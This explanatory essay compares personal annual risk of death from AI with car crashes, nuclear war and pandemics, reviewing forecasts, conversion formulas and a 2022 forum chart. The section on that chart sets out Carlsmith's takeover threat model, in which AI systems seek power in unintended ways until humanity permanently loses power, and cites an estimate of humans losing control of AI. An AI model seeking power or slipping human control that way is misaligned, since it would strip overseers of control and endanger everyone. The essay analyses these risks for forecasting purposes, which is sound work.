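# Comparing the probability of death from AI with other global catastrophic risks over time

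## What a comparative series has to measure

Global catastrophic risks are dangers that could kill people or wreck societies worldwide. The usual examples are nuclear war, pandemics, asteroid impacts, very large volcanic eruptions and, in most recent lists, artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers and forecasters have published probabilities for all of these, but mostly for one danger at a time and using different definitions. In 2022, a reader commenting on a chart that compared death from AI with ordinary causes of death asked for the other catastrophes to be included.

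Such a chart needs one line for each cause, with every line in the same unit and over the same years.

### The unit

A unit that suits both car crashes and nuclear wars is personal risk per year: the probability that a given person dies from a stated cause within one year, given that they are alive at the start of it. Ordinary mortality statistics already come in this form. For a catastrophe it takes one multiplication:

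personal risk = annual probability of the event × share killed

The share killed is the fraction of people who die if the catastrophe happens. If an event has a 1% chance of happening in a year and would kill 10% of humanity, the personal risk is 0.1%. If the death toll could vary, the formula uses the average share killed. The result applies to someone picked at random from the world's population, but a person who lives next to a missile base may face a much higher risk.

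Personal risk does not depend on whether people die together or separately. *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016), an essay on risk communication, compares two hazards. One kills 50 people a year, scattered across a country. The other has a one-in-ten chance of wiping out a neighbourhood of 5,000 at some point in the next decade. Both kill 50 people a year on average, but people tolerate the scattered deaths and not the threat to the neighbourhood. Personal risk also leaves out the loss of future generations, which some writers consider the main reason to worry about extinction.

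Many sources give a cumulative risk instead, meaning the probability that something happens at any time up to a stated date. To convert between the two, start from the chance of escape. If the annual risk is p, the chance of getting through one year without the event is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n years is (1 − p)^n. The cumulative risk P is what remains:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Solving for p gives the inverse:

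p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

For small probabilities, this is almost the same as multiplying or dividing by n. The approximation becomes less accurate as the probabilities grow. A 50% risk over a century corresponds to 0.69% a year, while dividing by 100 gives 0.5%.

Both formulas assume that p is the same every year, which is reasonable for asteroids but doubtful for a new technology. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) reviews estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the risk from unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human ones) at one in ten over the coming century. Spread evenly, that is about 0.105% a year. If all of the risk fell within twenty of the hundred years, it would be about 0.53% in each of those years and zero in the other eighty. The century figure is consistent with both patterns, so anyone who draws a yearly curve from it has to either get the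 shape from another source or draw it flat and state that the flat shape is an assumption.

The order of the steps also matters a little. It is safer to convert to an annual probability first and then multiply by the share killed, because a century can contain more than one catastrophe. The event in the earlier example, which has a 1% annual chance and kills 10% of people, has a 63% chance of happening at least once in a century, and a tenth of that is 6.3%. But a personal risk of 0.1% a year builds up to 9.5% over a century for someone who doesn't die of anything else.

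### Catastrophe, extinction and existential catastrophe

The multiplication only works if the source makes clear what event it is about, and sources mix three different outcomes.

A global catastrophe is an event whose death toll passes some threshold, though ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that the term has no single precise definition. One proposal sets the threshold at 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage. The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation that funds and publishes work on these dangers, sets it at 10% of the world's population, which is now about 800 million people, or eighty times the first proposal's death toll. Below, the term means an event that kills at least 10% of humanity within five years, unless a source uses a different threshold. Extinction is the death of all or nearly all humans. An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other permanent, drastic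 loss of humanity's prospects, such as an unending dictatorship, and it need not kill anyone.

Extinction is the easiest of these to convert because the share killed is close to 1, so the personal risk roughly equals the probability of the event. With a 10% threshold, the share killed could be anything from 10% to 100%, so the personal risk is between a tenth of the event's probability and all of it. A threshold also leaves out deaths from smaller events. The 1918 influenza, which killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population by the estimates ÓhÉigeartaigh cites, would not count.

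A probability of existential catastrophe cannot be converted into a probability of death until someone says how much of it belongs to outcomes that kill people. ÓhÉigeartaigh uses "existential" and "extinction" interchangeably, which is reasonable in a review of what could kill everyone, and describes Ord's one in ten for AI as a likelihood of extinction. But that figure is part of Ord's one-in-six total for existential catastrophe. Treating it as a likelihood of extinction on a chart of deaths would raise the AI line by an unknown amount.

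The choice of outcome can also change which danger ranks highest. *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* (Rowe and Beard, 2018) catalogues published estimates, including a set that Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong produced for the Global Challenges Foundation in 2015. Pamlin and Armstrong gave most dangers two probabilities. The first was for an impact that could start a chain of events ending in the collapse of civilisation. The second was for the end of that chain, either a collapse into great suffering with no recovery or the death of everyone.

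| Danger | Period covered | Could set off a collapse | Permanent collapse or extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 100 years | 5% | 0.005% |
| Extreme climate change | 200 years | 5% | 0.01% |
| Synthetic biology | 100 years | 1% | 0.01% |
| Asteroid impact | 100 years | 0.01% | 0.00013% |
| AI | 100 years | 0–10% | 0–10% |

The probability for nuclear war drops by a factor of 1,000 from the left column to the right, but the probability for AI does not drop. Comparing the nuclear figure on the left with the AI figure on the right would therefore compare the chance of a nuclear war with the chance that AI ends the world. Figures within a column are not all directly comparable either, because the climate row covers twice as many years as the others.

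### Estimate date and period covered

A probability about the future has an estimate date, which is when someone gave it, and a period covered, which is the future years it applies to. For example, in July 2008 an informal survey at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford produced an estimate of 19% for the risk of human extinction before 2100. The estimate date is July 2008 and the period covered is about 92 years.

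"Over time" can describe two different charts. One plots the annual risk for each future year, as estimated on a single date. The other shows how people's answers to the same question changed across successive dates. A rise in the second chart does not necessarily mean that the world became more dangerous, because forecasters may only have learned more about a danger that already existed.

When estimates made in different years share a fixed end date, the later ones cover a shorter period. The 2008 estimate of 19% by 2100 comes to about 0.23% a year. If a similar group gave 19% again in 2026, with only 74 years left, it would mean about 0.28% a year. Each estimate needs to be converted to an annual probability, based on the years remaining when it was made, before the series can show a trend.

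### Counts, models and judgement

The probabilities come from counts of past events, from models, or from people's judgement. A count gives a base rate, which is how often this kind of event has happened before. In one example from Rowe and Beard's catalogue, about ten influenza pandemics in 250 years give a base rate of about 4% a year. A model breaks an event into steps or physical processes and calculates how likely they are to end in disaster. Judgement means asking people, individually or in panels. Many published figures combine these methods. For instance, estimates of nuclear war often multiply a count of past crises by someone's guess at how likely each was to escalate.

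Some causes don't have all three. Humanity has never gone extinct, so there are no past cases to count, and ÓhÉigeartaigh concludes that for entirely unprecedented developments researchers must rely mainly on experts' subjective judgement. AI is largely such a development, but on a chart its line would look as reliable as one based on centuries of records. Rowe and Beard suggest attaching a statement of confidence to each probability, as the UN's climate panel does, to show how much evidence supports the number and how far experts agree on it.

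They also urge readers to ask what a number was for. Some probabilities are predictions. Others serve only to rank dangers, so their order matters more than their values. Others are placeholders that let work on another problem go ahead, and for these, agreement matters more than accuracy. Once someone copies a placeholder into another document, it looks exactly like a prediction.

### The 2016 car-crash claim

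In *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, a report for the Global Challenges Foundation, Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues cited a 0.1% annual chance of human extinction, a figure from the *Stern Review*, the British government's 2006 study of the economics of climate change. They wrote that if that figure was correct, a typical person was over five times likelier to die in an extinction event than in a car crash. An article in *The Atlantic* changed "typical person" to "the average American", in the wording reposted in Afflictor's *The Average American Is More Than Five Times Likelier To Die*.

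Extinction kills everyone, so a 0.1% annual probability of extinction is also a 0.1% annual risk of death for each person, or 1 in 1,000. Over a century, the risk becomes 1 − 0.999^100, or 9.5%. The report put an American's annual chance of dying in a car crash at 1 in 9,395, or about 0.0106%. The annual extinction risk is 9.4 times as high, so "over five times" is correct and, if anything, an understatement.

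The crash figure is well supported. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from the US road-safety agency NHTSA, gives 39,254 deaths for 2024 and an estimated 36,640 for 2025. In a population of about 340 million, the risk of death was about 1 in 8,700 in 2024 and 1 in 9,300 in 2025. These rates cover only the US, though, whereas extinction would be worldwide. A full series would have to use one population throughout.

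Some of the press coverage compared risks over different periods. Geier (2016), in the *Fortune* article *Don’t Worry About Car Crashes, You’re Just Going to Die*, compared the 9.5% extinction figure for a century with a lifetime crash risk of 1 in 120, which the article misstated as 1.2% instead of 0.83%. Over a 79-year lifetime, the extinction figure is 7.6%, about nine times the crash risk.

In the Stern Review, the economist Nicholas Stern saw no ethical reason to give less weight to the welfare of future people, except that they might never exist. He therefore included a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction in his model, which reduces the weight of welfare a century ahead by 9.5%. According to Rowe and Beard, Stern picked a figure that his audience would not find too low, since most of them wanted to discount the future more heavily. Rowe and Beard class it as a number for coordination,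 not prediction, and point out that it does not describe extinction through climate change. Their own catalogue lists it as a 10% probability of extinction by the end of the century, although 0.1% a year from 2006 to 2100 comes to 9.0%.

Soon after the *Atlantic* article came out, the Tumblr post *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* traced how the presentation of the number had changed. The report's main text said the *Stern Review* had "suggested" 0.1%, a full-page pull quote called it an "estimate", and *The Atlantic* then presented it without conditions. *The end is nigh!* (Cook, 2016) reported that the report's authors had to qualify the statistic within days. The Global Priorities Project, the Oxford group behind the report, posted errata that accepted the criticism and linked to it. *The Atlantic* revised its text and added a correction note, which misstated the figure as a ".01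 chance" instead of .001.

There was also confusion about the outcome. Cook distinguishes extinction from "a mere global catastrophe" that kills a tenth of the population. According to *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events*, however, the report defines a mass extinction event as one that kills at least 10%. The difference is large enough to make the claim false. If 0.1% were the annual probability of an event that killed exactly 10% of people, a person's annual risk of dying in it would be 0.01%, slightly less than the risk of dying in a crash.

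Torres (2016) repeated the comparison that summer, after the correction, in *Existential Risks Are More Likely to Kill You Than Terrorism*. Torres acknowledged that Stern's number was only an assumption, but argued that scholars who had looked at the evidence mostly gave higher figures, citing the 19% from the 2008 survey, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's view that anything below 25% would be misguided, and the astronomer Martin Rees's even odds for the century. Torres concluded that the average person was 19, 25 or even 50 times more likely to meet an existential catastrophe than to die in a car crash. But the 19% is for extinction, Bostrom's 25% is for existential catastrophe, and Rees was writing about the survival of civilisation. Only the survey figure converts directly into deaths. It works out to 0.23% a year, about 21 times the crash rate, and comes from an informal poll of people who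 had chosen to attend a conference about catastrophes.

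## A 2022 chart of death from AI and from ordinary causes

In July 2022, a 23-year-old man in the UK, writing under a pseudonym, posted a chart of his own risk of death to the Effective Altruism Forum. *My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk* (AISafetyIsNotLongtermist, 2022) estimated that he had a 3.7% chance of dying from AI within thirty years and a 5.3% chance of dying from anything else. AI therefore made up 41% of his total 9% chance of dying by 2052.

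As the pseudonym suggests, he wanted to separate concern about AI from longtermism, the view that the welfare of people in the far future should weigh heavily in decisions now. He argued that if AI could plausibly kill people alive today, nobody needs a theory about future generations to worry about it.

### How the author built the chart

The AI line has two inputs. The first is a forecast of when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, will arrive. It comes from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, using comparisons with the human brain and with evolution, and then projected when someone could afford it. Her spreadsheet gives the cumulative probability that AGI will have arrived by each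 year, so the probability that it arrives in a particular year is that year's figure minus the previous year's.

The second input is the risk of catastrophe once AGI exists. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) breaks one route to catastrophe into six premises and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
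| People can build AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks that confer it | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
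| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product of all the premises' probabilities is about 5%. The chart uses 7.9%, the product without the first premise, because Cotra's forecast replaces that premise. For each year, the author multiplied Cotra's probability of AGI by 7.9%. The results add up to 3.7% by 2052, which implies that Cotra's forecast gave about a 47% chance of AGI by then.

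The chart places AI deaths earlier than its sources imply. It uses Cotra's forecast as the date AGI arrives, but Cotra was forecasting when a very capable system would become affordable to train, which could be some years before anyone built it. The chart also puts every AI death in the year AGI arrives, although Carlsmith's catastrophe could happen at any time up to 2070. It applies the same 7.9% risk to every arrival date, even though its author expected the risk to be much higher if AGI came soon and left less time to make it safe.

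For the other line he used a UK life table, which lists the probability of dying between one birthday and the next at each age. If q₂₃ is that probability at age 23, the chance of dying within thirty years is:

1 − (1 − q₂₃)(1 − q₂₄) … (1 − q₅₂) = 5.3%

The author called these "natural" deaths, but the table covers every cause, including accidents and suicide. He could not easily find figures for separate causes, so he reasoned that no single cause was responsible for more than a quarter of all deaths, which would put the largest at about 1.3% over the thirty years. AI, at 3.7%, could therefore be his most likely cause of early death while still being less likely than all the ordinary causes combined. AI would still come first among the causes he considered even if Carlsmith's number were almost three times too high.

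The 41% depends heavily on the age and the cut-off. In the author's model, extending the period far enough would bring the probability of an ordinary death to 100%, while the probability of death from AI could never pass 7.9%. nostalgebraist, commenting on the copy of the post on the discussion site LessWrong, objected that the statistic should not motivate anyone, because people who die young must have died of something that kills young people. The same reasoning would make buses look more important than Alzheimer's disease. nostalgebraist said the calculation would suit only someone who placed no value on life after 2052. AISafetyIsNotLongtermist mostly agreed, and had already written that self-interest alone probably would not justify working on AI safety, because one person can change the risk so little. He added that people who die early lose more years of life than people who die late.

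### Losing power and losing lives

None of Carlsmith's premises mentions deaths. A commenter on the chart pointed out that the 7.9% is a risk of existential catastrophe, not of extinction.

Carlsmith gives no estimate of the share of people the catastrophe would kill, and the author had in effect set it at 100%. At 50%, the AI line would fall to 1.85% and AI's part of the total to 26%. AI would remain a more likely cause of death than the largest ordinary cause as long as the catastrophe killed more than about 36% of people on average.

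The figure may also be too low. Carlsmith treated his total as a lower bound on the probability of catastrophe from power-seeking AI, because some catastrophes could happen without all six premises being true. He would have added a percentage point or two for those. He also left out other dangers, such as people using AI to seize power, so a chart of all deaths from AI would need to include deaths from misuse.

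### A tenfold error in either direction

Several commenters disliked seeing the two lines side by side. One thought it misleading to compare a forecast based on recorded deaths with a prediction about something that has never happened. The author replied that the life table was also a prediction. It assumes that death rates will stay the same for thirty years, with no medical progress, severe pandemic or major war. He accepted that the AI figure was much less certain, but saw this as a difference of degree and thought it reasonable to compare any two estimates of the same quantity.

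Another commenter wanted error bounds and suggested that even a factor of ten each way would be too narrow for something so speculative. That range would put the AI line between 0.37% and 37%, and AI's share of the total between about 6.5% and 87%. The commenter did not think a range that wide could support the post's title.

The author questioned what an interval around a probability, such as "0.5% to 50%", would mean. A range for a building's height describes uncertainty about the height, but a probability of 5% is already a statement of uncertainty. His best answer was that the interval would be the set of probabilities he might reach after thinking for much longer.

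That answer is good enough to make the range useful, and Carlsmith had already tried something similar. When he used low and high values for his premises, his 5% estimate moved to about 1% or about 40%. His central estimate also varied between roughly 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and what he was thinking about. One careful person's own judgement therefore varied by about a factor of ten. The comparison is still meaningful, but the ranking of AI against ordinary causes depends on which of those values a reader accepts.

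The author suspected two opposing biases. Almost everyone who had seriously estimated when AGI would arrive or how dangerous it would be was already worried about it, which could push the numbers up. But the published numbers were lower than his own. He guessed a 25% risk given AGI and a 50% chance of AGI by 2040, which together give a 12.5% risk by 2040 alone.

### The missing catastrophes

The chart included no global catastrophe other than AI. One commenter asked for a caveat because readers might conclude that AI outweighed everything else, and then tested the point with the author's spreadsheet. The commenter assumed a 0.39% annual chance of a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia and a 50% chance that a given Briton would die in it, but noted that others had estimated a much lower chance of war.

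Those assumptions give a personal risk of 0.195% a year, or 5.7% over thirty years (5.5% if only one such war could happen in the period). Both figures put nuclear war above AI and above all ordinary causes combined. Adding nuclear war as a third line at 5.7% lowers AI's share of the total from 41% to 25% and makes the post's title false. For AI to equal nuclear war, the annual chance of war would have to be about 0.25% instead of 0.39%.

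The author was surprised, and wrote that he had relied on discussions of extinction, in which AI tends to dominate, and had not considered how much catastrophes that most people survive add to an individual's risk of death. He also thought it more plausible that a future engineered pandemic would kill 10–50% of humanity than all of it. He added a caveat to the forum post, but the LessWrong copy doesn't have it.

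Another reader asked for a further series to compare AI with catastrophes that are already possible. This reader expected estimates for those catastrophes to vary less than estimates for AI.

Another commenter was thinking of making a similar chart, a medical infographic ranking catastrophes among the causes of death for Americans of college age, for whom suicide and vehicle accidents each came to about 1 in 6,000 a year. Someone else suggested drawing it twice, once for today and once for 2050, so that readers could see the AI risk grow. Showing the change would also be useful because, as a further commenter observed, national risk assessments may look only two years ahead, and would miss a danger that rises from almost nothing now to 10% a year in fifty years.

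### Counting each death once

The reader who requested the series also asked whether the probability of an ordinary death should fall as the probability of death from AI rises, since a person can die only once. The reader proposed multiplying the ordinary risk by one minus the AI risk.

On LessWrong, nostalgebraist found the same problem in the AI figures. The chart's author had reduced each year's ordinary deaths to allow for people who had already died, but had not done so for AI deaths, so the AI line included some people who would already be dead when the catastrophe came. The author replied that he had copied Cotra's yearly figures unchanged and that the difference was small.

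Statisticians call this a problem of competing risks. The solution is to go through the years in order and apply each cause only to the people who are still alive. Let aₜ be the annual risk of death from AI in year t and nₜ the annual risk from ordinary causes, both for someone alive at the start of that year. The chance of surviving the first t years is:

Sₜ = (1 − a₁ − n₁)(1 − a₂ − n₂) … (1 − aₜ − nₜ)

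The probability of dying from AI within T years, known as its cumulative incidence, is then:

a₁ + S₁a₂ + S₂a₃ + … + S₍T−1₎a_T

The formula for ordinary deaths is the same with n in place of a. Cotra's yearly probabilities describe each year as seen from 2020, so each one, after being multiplied by 7.9%, must be divided by the chance that no AI catastrophe has happened before that year. The result goes into the formula.

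The total can be calculated without the yearly figures. If the two risks are independent, the chance of surviving both is 0.963 × 0.947, or 91.2%, so the chance of dying is 8.8%. Simple addition gives 9.0% because it double-counts cases in which a person would have died from both an ordinary cause and an AI catastrophe.

Each double-counted case should be assigned to whichever death would have come first. If the two risks rise in proportion over the thirty years, the probability of death is about 3.6% from AI and 5.2% from ordinary causes, so AI's share stays at 41%. The reader's formula gives 3.7% and 5.1%. Its total is correct, but it assigns every double-counted case to AI, as if the AI catastrophe always came first.

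The correction grows with the size of the risks. With the nuclear line included, the three causes add up to 14.7%, but the correct total is 14.0%. Over a lifetime, simple addition would give 107.9%. The full method is therefore necessary for a series with many causes and long periods, although it makes little difference to the 2022 chart.

### How the inputs have aged

The 7.9% was already out of date when the author used it. Two months earlier, in May 2022, Carlsmith had added a note raising his overall estimate from about 5% to more than 10%, but he did not publish new probabilities for the individual premises. If the first premise stayed at 65%, the risk given AGI would be at least 15.4%, and the AI line in the original chart would rise from 3.7% to 7.2%. AI would then be more likely to kill the author by 2052 than all ordinary causes combined. The increase would be smaller if the first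 premise had also become more likely.

Carlsmith's later estimate, in *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, is harder to plot because it covers his own lifetime instead of the period up to 2070. He again put the risk above 10%, and the outcome is still that humanity permanently loses power.

Cotra moved her forecast earlier a month after the chart appeared. *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gave a 60% chance of transformative AI by about 2050, whereas her previous forecast did not reach 60% until about 2064. The main reason was that she now required less of the AI. She had imagined a system that could do almost everything a remote worker does, but now thought that automating AI research would be enough, since the resulting systems could quickly automate the rest. She had also underestimated, by a factor of nearly ten, how much computation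 a dollar bought in 2020.

Even the revised dates now look late to many forecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, written in 2026, traces most of the error to one parameter. Cotra expected better algorithms to make training about 30% more efficient each year, but the real improvement was about 200%. Together with growth in spending and hardware, this increased the effective computation available for training by a factor of 10.7 a year, compared with the roughly 3.6 she had expected. Cotra had said that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

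*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports AGI forecasts made in spring 2026 by the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regularly surveyed group of AI scientists, economists and other specialists, in its eighth wave. AGI here means a commercial system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile of skill in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts, also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

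These are forecasts of a vote that could take place some time after AGI arrived. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes how the panel's organisers reported answers about future panellists' votes as if they were probabilities of rapid AI progress, and later corrected the wording.

The panel may be underestimating how fast AI is improving. Its median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the evaluation organisation METR estimated 3.1 hours for one model.

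The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives much earlier dates. It forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning AI good enough that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his colleague Brendan Halstead gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. The group's forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically possible.

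However, an automated coder is not yet AGI. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, points out that AI does best at software, partly because a computer can check whether code works and companies can train AI on the result. AI could lag by many years on long, messy projects without such feedback.

### The AI line with a 2026 timeline

The expert panel's forecast is the easiest to put into the chart because it covers AGI and gives a range of dates. The example here is a man aged 23 in 2026, whose thirty years end in 2056. It assumes that the probability rises evenly between the panel's dates, that a vote to recognise AGI coincides with its arrival, and that the original 7.9%, the 100% share killed and the 5.3% for ordinary causes still apply.

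If AGI arrives before 2100, the chance that it arrives by 2056 is 50% plus six-fifteenths of the next 25%, or 60%. Multiplying this by the panel's 80% gives 48%, and multiplying that by 7.9% gives a 3.8% risk of death from AI. The table compares this with the results of other inputs, using the author's simple addition to match his results.

| Timeline | Period ends | AGI by then | Risk given AGI | Death from AI | AI's share of total |
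|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 (original chart) | 2052 | 47% | 7.9% | 3.7% | 41% |
| Cotra, 2022 | 2052 | at least 60% | 7.9% | at least 4.7% | at least 47% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | 2056 | 48% | 7.9% | 3.8% | 42% |
| Same, with Carlsmith's revised risk | 2056 | 48% | at least 15.4% | at least 7.4% | at least 58% |
| AGI certain within thirty years | any | 100% | 7.9% | 7.9% | 60% |

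Using the experts' 2026 forecast barely changes the 2022 result. Even if AGI were certain to arrive within the thirty years, the AI line would rise only to 7.9%, roughly twice the original figure. Over that period, the risk given AGI therefore matters at least as much as the date AGI arrives, and there is less evidence for estimating it.

The date matters far more over a shorter period. On the same assumptions, and with an even rise up to 2039, the panel's forecast gives about a 1% risk of death from AI by January 2035. If AGI immediately followed an automated coder, Halstead's 80% would give a 6.3% risk by the same date. Two yearly series could therefore reach similar values in 2056 but differ by a factor of six in their first decade.

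Cotra has since made a one-year forecast, which avoids some of this conversion. Around the start of 2026, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she gave a 5% chance that AI would outperform the world's top experts in every field by the end of the year, and a 0.5% chance that humans would irrecoverably lose control of some AI systems. For comparison, the 5.3% chance of death from ordinary causes averages 0.18% a year. But like Carlsmith's figure, the 0.5% can't go on the chart without an estimate of the share of people who would die.

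## Pandemics, asteroids and volcanic eruptions

One of the readers who wanted other catastrophes added to the 2022 chart expected estimates for them to vary less than those for AI. Natural pandemics, asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions are a fair test of this because all three have happened before and left records.

### Counting past events

A base rate is the number of events divided by the number of years counted. It depends on the start year and on how many deaths an event must cause to be counted.

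*Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, an essay on forecasting, counts catastrophes using Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters. Since 1500, eleven events have each killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, a rate of about 2% a year. The rate is about 8% a year for a threshold of 0.1% of the population, and the essay estimates 0.2% a year for a threshold of 10%. The last figure relies on a pattern in the data, in which events ten times as deadly are about ten times as rare.

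The full list has seventeen events above the 1% threshold, but only six of them happened before 1500. Starting in the year 1 would therefore give a rate of at most 0.8% a year instead of 2%. According to the essay, this is probably mostly because fewer records survive from earlier centuries. Starting in 1950 would also give a lower rate, but in this case because the events themselves became less frequent. Using the 0.1% threshold, the essay lists nine famines and five major wars in the first half of the twentieth century and one of each in the second half. The number of epidemics fell from two to one, and COVID-19 has since added another.

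The 2% cannot serve as a pandemic line, because only four of the seventeen events were epidemics. Eight were famines and five were wars.

New death counts can also move an event across a threshold years later. *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential* (Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues, 2023) compares two death tolls for COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021. Governments reported 5.42 million deaths, or 0.07% of humanity. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimated 14.8 million excess deaths, or 0.19%, meaning deaths beyond the number that earlier trends would have produced. COVID-19 therefore passes a 0.1% threshold only if excess deaths count. The gap was largest in poorer regions, and in India the excess was ten times the reported toll. Some excess deaths had indirect causes, such as overloaded hospitals. Madhav and colleagues consider 11–12 million direct deaths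 consistent with the WHO's work.

The table shows how this affects a count of respiratory pandemics that killed at least 10 million people. Only the 1918 influenza and COVID-19 qualify since 1900.

| COVID-19 toll used | Count from 1900 | Count from 1919 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported deaths | 1 pandemic, 0.8% a year | None, 0% a year |
| Excess deaths | 2 pandemics, 1.6% a year | 1 pandemic, 0.9% a year |

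### A curve fitted to four centuries of epidemics

Very large pandemics are too rare for a count of them to give a reliable probability, but smaller epidemics can show how quickly the probability falls as severity rises. In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) collected records of 476 epidemics since 1600. To study severity, they used only the 395 epidemics up to 1945, because vaccines and effective treatments cut short many later ones. They had death tolls for 182 of these. Another 108 had killed fewer than 10,000 people each, and for the remaining 105 they knew only the date and duration.

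They measured each epidemic by its intensity, which is the number of deaths divided by the world's population and by the epidemic's length in years. The 1918 influenza killed about 32 million people over three years, so its intensity was 5.7 deaths per 1,000 people per year. They then fitted a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard curve for extreme events. It gives the chance that an epidemic, once it has started, exceeds an intensity i:

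H(i) = 0.38 × (1 + 1.40 × (i − 0.001) / 0.0113)^(−1/1.40)

The 0.38 is the share of recorded epidemics that exceeded the lowest intensity the curve covers, equivalent to about 8,000 deaths a year today. At the 1918 influenza's intensity of 5.7, the curve gives 0.35%, so about one epidemic in 285 is at least as intense as that one.

The annual probability also depends on how many epidemics start each year, which has varied ninefold since 1600. Marani and colleagues calculated a separate probability for each twenty-year period, assuming that the number of epidemics changes but the severity curve stays the same. The annual probability of an epidemic at least as intense as the 1918 influenza ranged from 0.11% to 0.89%, and was 0.55% around 1918. At the 2000–2019 rate, which works out to about one new epidemic every three years, the probability is now 0.114%, or 1 in 877. It would rise to 1 in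 292 if new diseases emerged three times as often, which Marani and colleagues think is possible within decades.

These figures come from *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023), published nineteen months after the original article. The original gave annual probabilities of 1 in 400 for an epidemic like that of 1918 and 1 in 59 for one as intense as COVID-19. The second is now 1 in 129. The summary box in the corrected article still gives a 38% chance of experiencing a pandemic similar to COVID-19 in one's lifetime, but the corrected value is 17%. Both percentages are for an epidemic eight times as intense as COVID-19, to allow for the deaths that lockdowns and other measures prevented. Without that allowance, the corrected rate gives a 54% chance over a century.

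That intensity was calculated from 3.5 million reported deaths in 72 weeks. Using the WHO's estimate of excess deaths would make it almost three times as high. On the corrected curve, an epidemic of that higher intensity has an annual probability of about 1 in 260 instead of 1 in 129.

The curve is harder to turn into a personal risk, because that requires the average share of people killed. When the second parameter of a generalised Pareto distribution (here 1.40) is above 1, the distribution has no finite average, because extremely severe events contribute too much to it. The calculation therefore needs an upper limit on how many people an epidemic can kill. Assuming every epidemic lasts three years, the personal risk is about 0.01% a year if none can kill more than 10% of humanity, and about 0.02% if one could kill everyone. On the same assumption, the curve gives about a 0.03% annual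 chance of an epidemic that kills at least 10% of people, but this estimate extrapolates well beyond any epidemic in the data.

### A hundred thousand simulated years

Madhav and colleagues, most of them at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, took a different approach in their paper for the Center for Global Development, a research organisation. They built a computer model of how respiratory viruses spread through the world's population. For each simulated outbreak, the model sets values for where the virus first infects people, how easily it spreads and how well countries respond, then simulates its spread until transmission stops. They simulated the next year 100,000 times and counted the deaths in each simulation.

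| Deaths worldwide | Chance in 1 year | Chance in 10 years | Chance in 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 million | 6.3% | 48% | 80% |
| At least 10 million | 4.2% | 35% | 66% |
| At least 100 million | 0.6% | 5.8% | 14% |

Pandemics in the model kill an average of 2.5 million people a year, about two-thirds of them from influenza and the rest from new coronaviruses. In the model's population of 7.8 billion, that is a personal risk of 0.032% a year, or about 1 in 3,100. Over thirty years, the risk is about 1% for the average person worldwide, roughly a quarter of the 3.7% for AI in the 2022 chart.

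Almost no simulated year has a death toll close to the average. In nine simulated years out of ten, at most about 1,400 people die, while the 1.4% of outbreaks that kill more than 50 million people account for 68% of all deaths. A person's risk therefore depends mainly on pandemics several times deadlier than COVID-19, for which there is the least evidence. The published confidence intervals reflect only random variation between sets of simulated years, not the possibility that the model is wrong.

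The model gives higher probabilities than the historical curve. By Marani and colleagues' figures, the 1918 influenza killed about 1.7% of humanity. In the simulations, the annual probability of a pandemic that kills at least that share is between 0.3% and 0.5%, compared with 0.114% from the curve. The model's probabilities also look somewhat high compared with the number of pandemics that have occurred. At 4.2% a year, about five respiratory pandemics since 1900 should have killed at least 10 million people, but only two did. If the rate had been constant, the chance of seeing two or fewer would have been about one in ten. However, Madhav and colleagues believe outbreaks are becoming more frequent as people have more contact with wild animals and travel further, so a forecast could be above the historical rate and still be correct.

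They also put the annual probability of a pandemic at least as deadly as COVID-19 at 2–3%, and cite 6.5 million reported deaths by the end of 2022. But elsewhere they give a 4.5% chance of a pandemic with more than 8 million deaths, and in their results 2–3% corresponds to roughly 20–35 million deaths. The 2–3% estimate therefore fits COVID-19 only if the true toll was at least three times the reported one.

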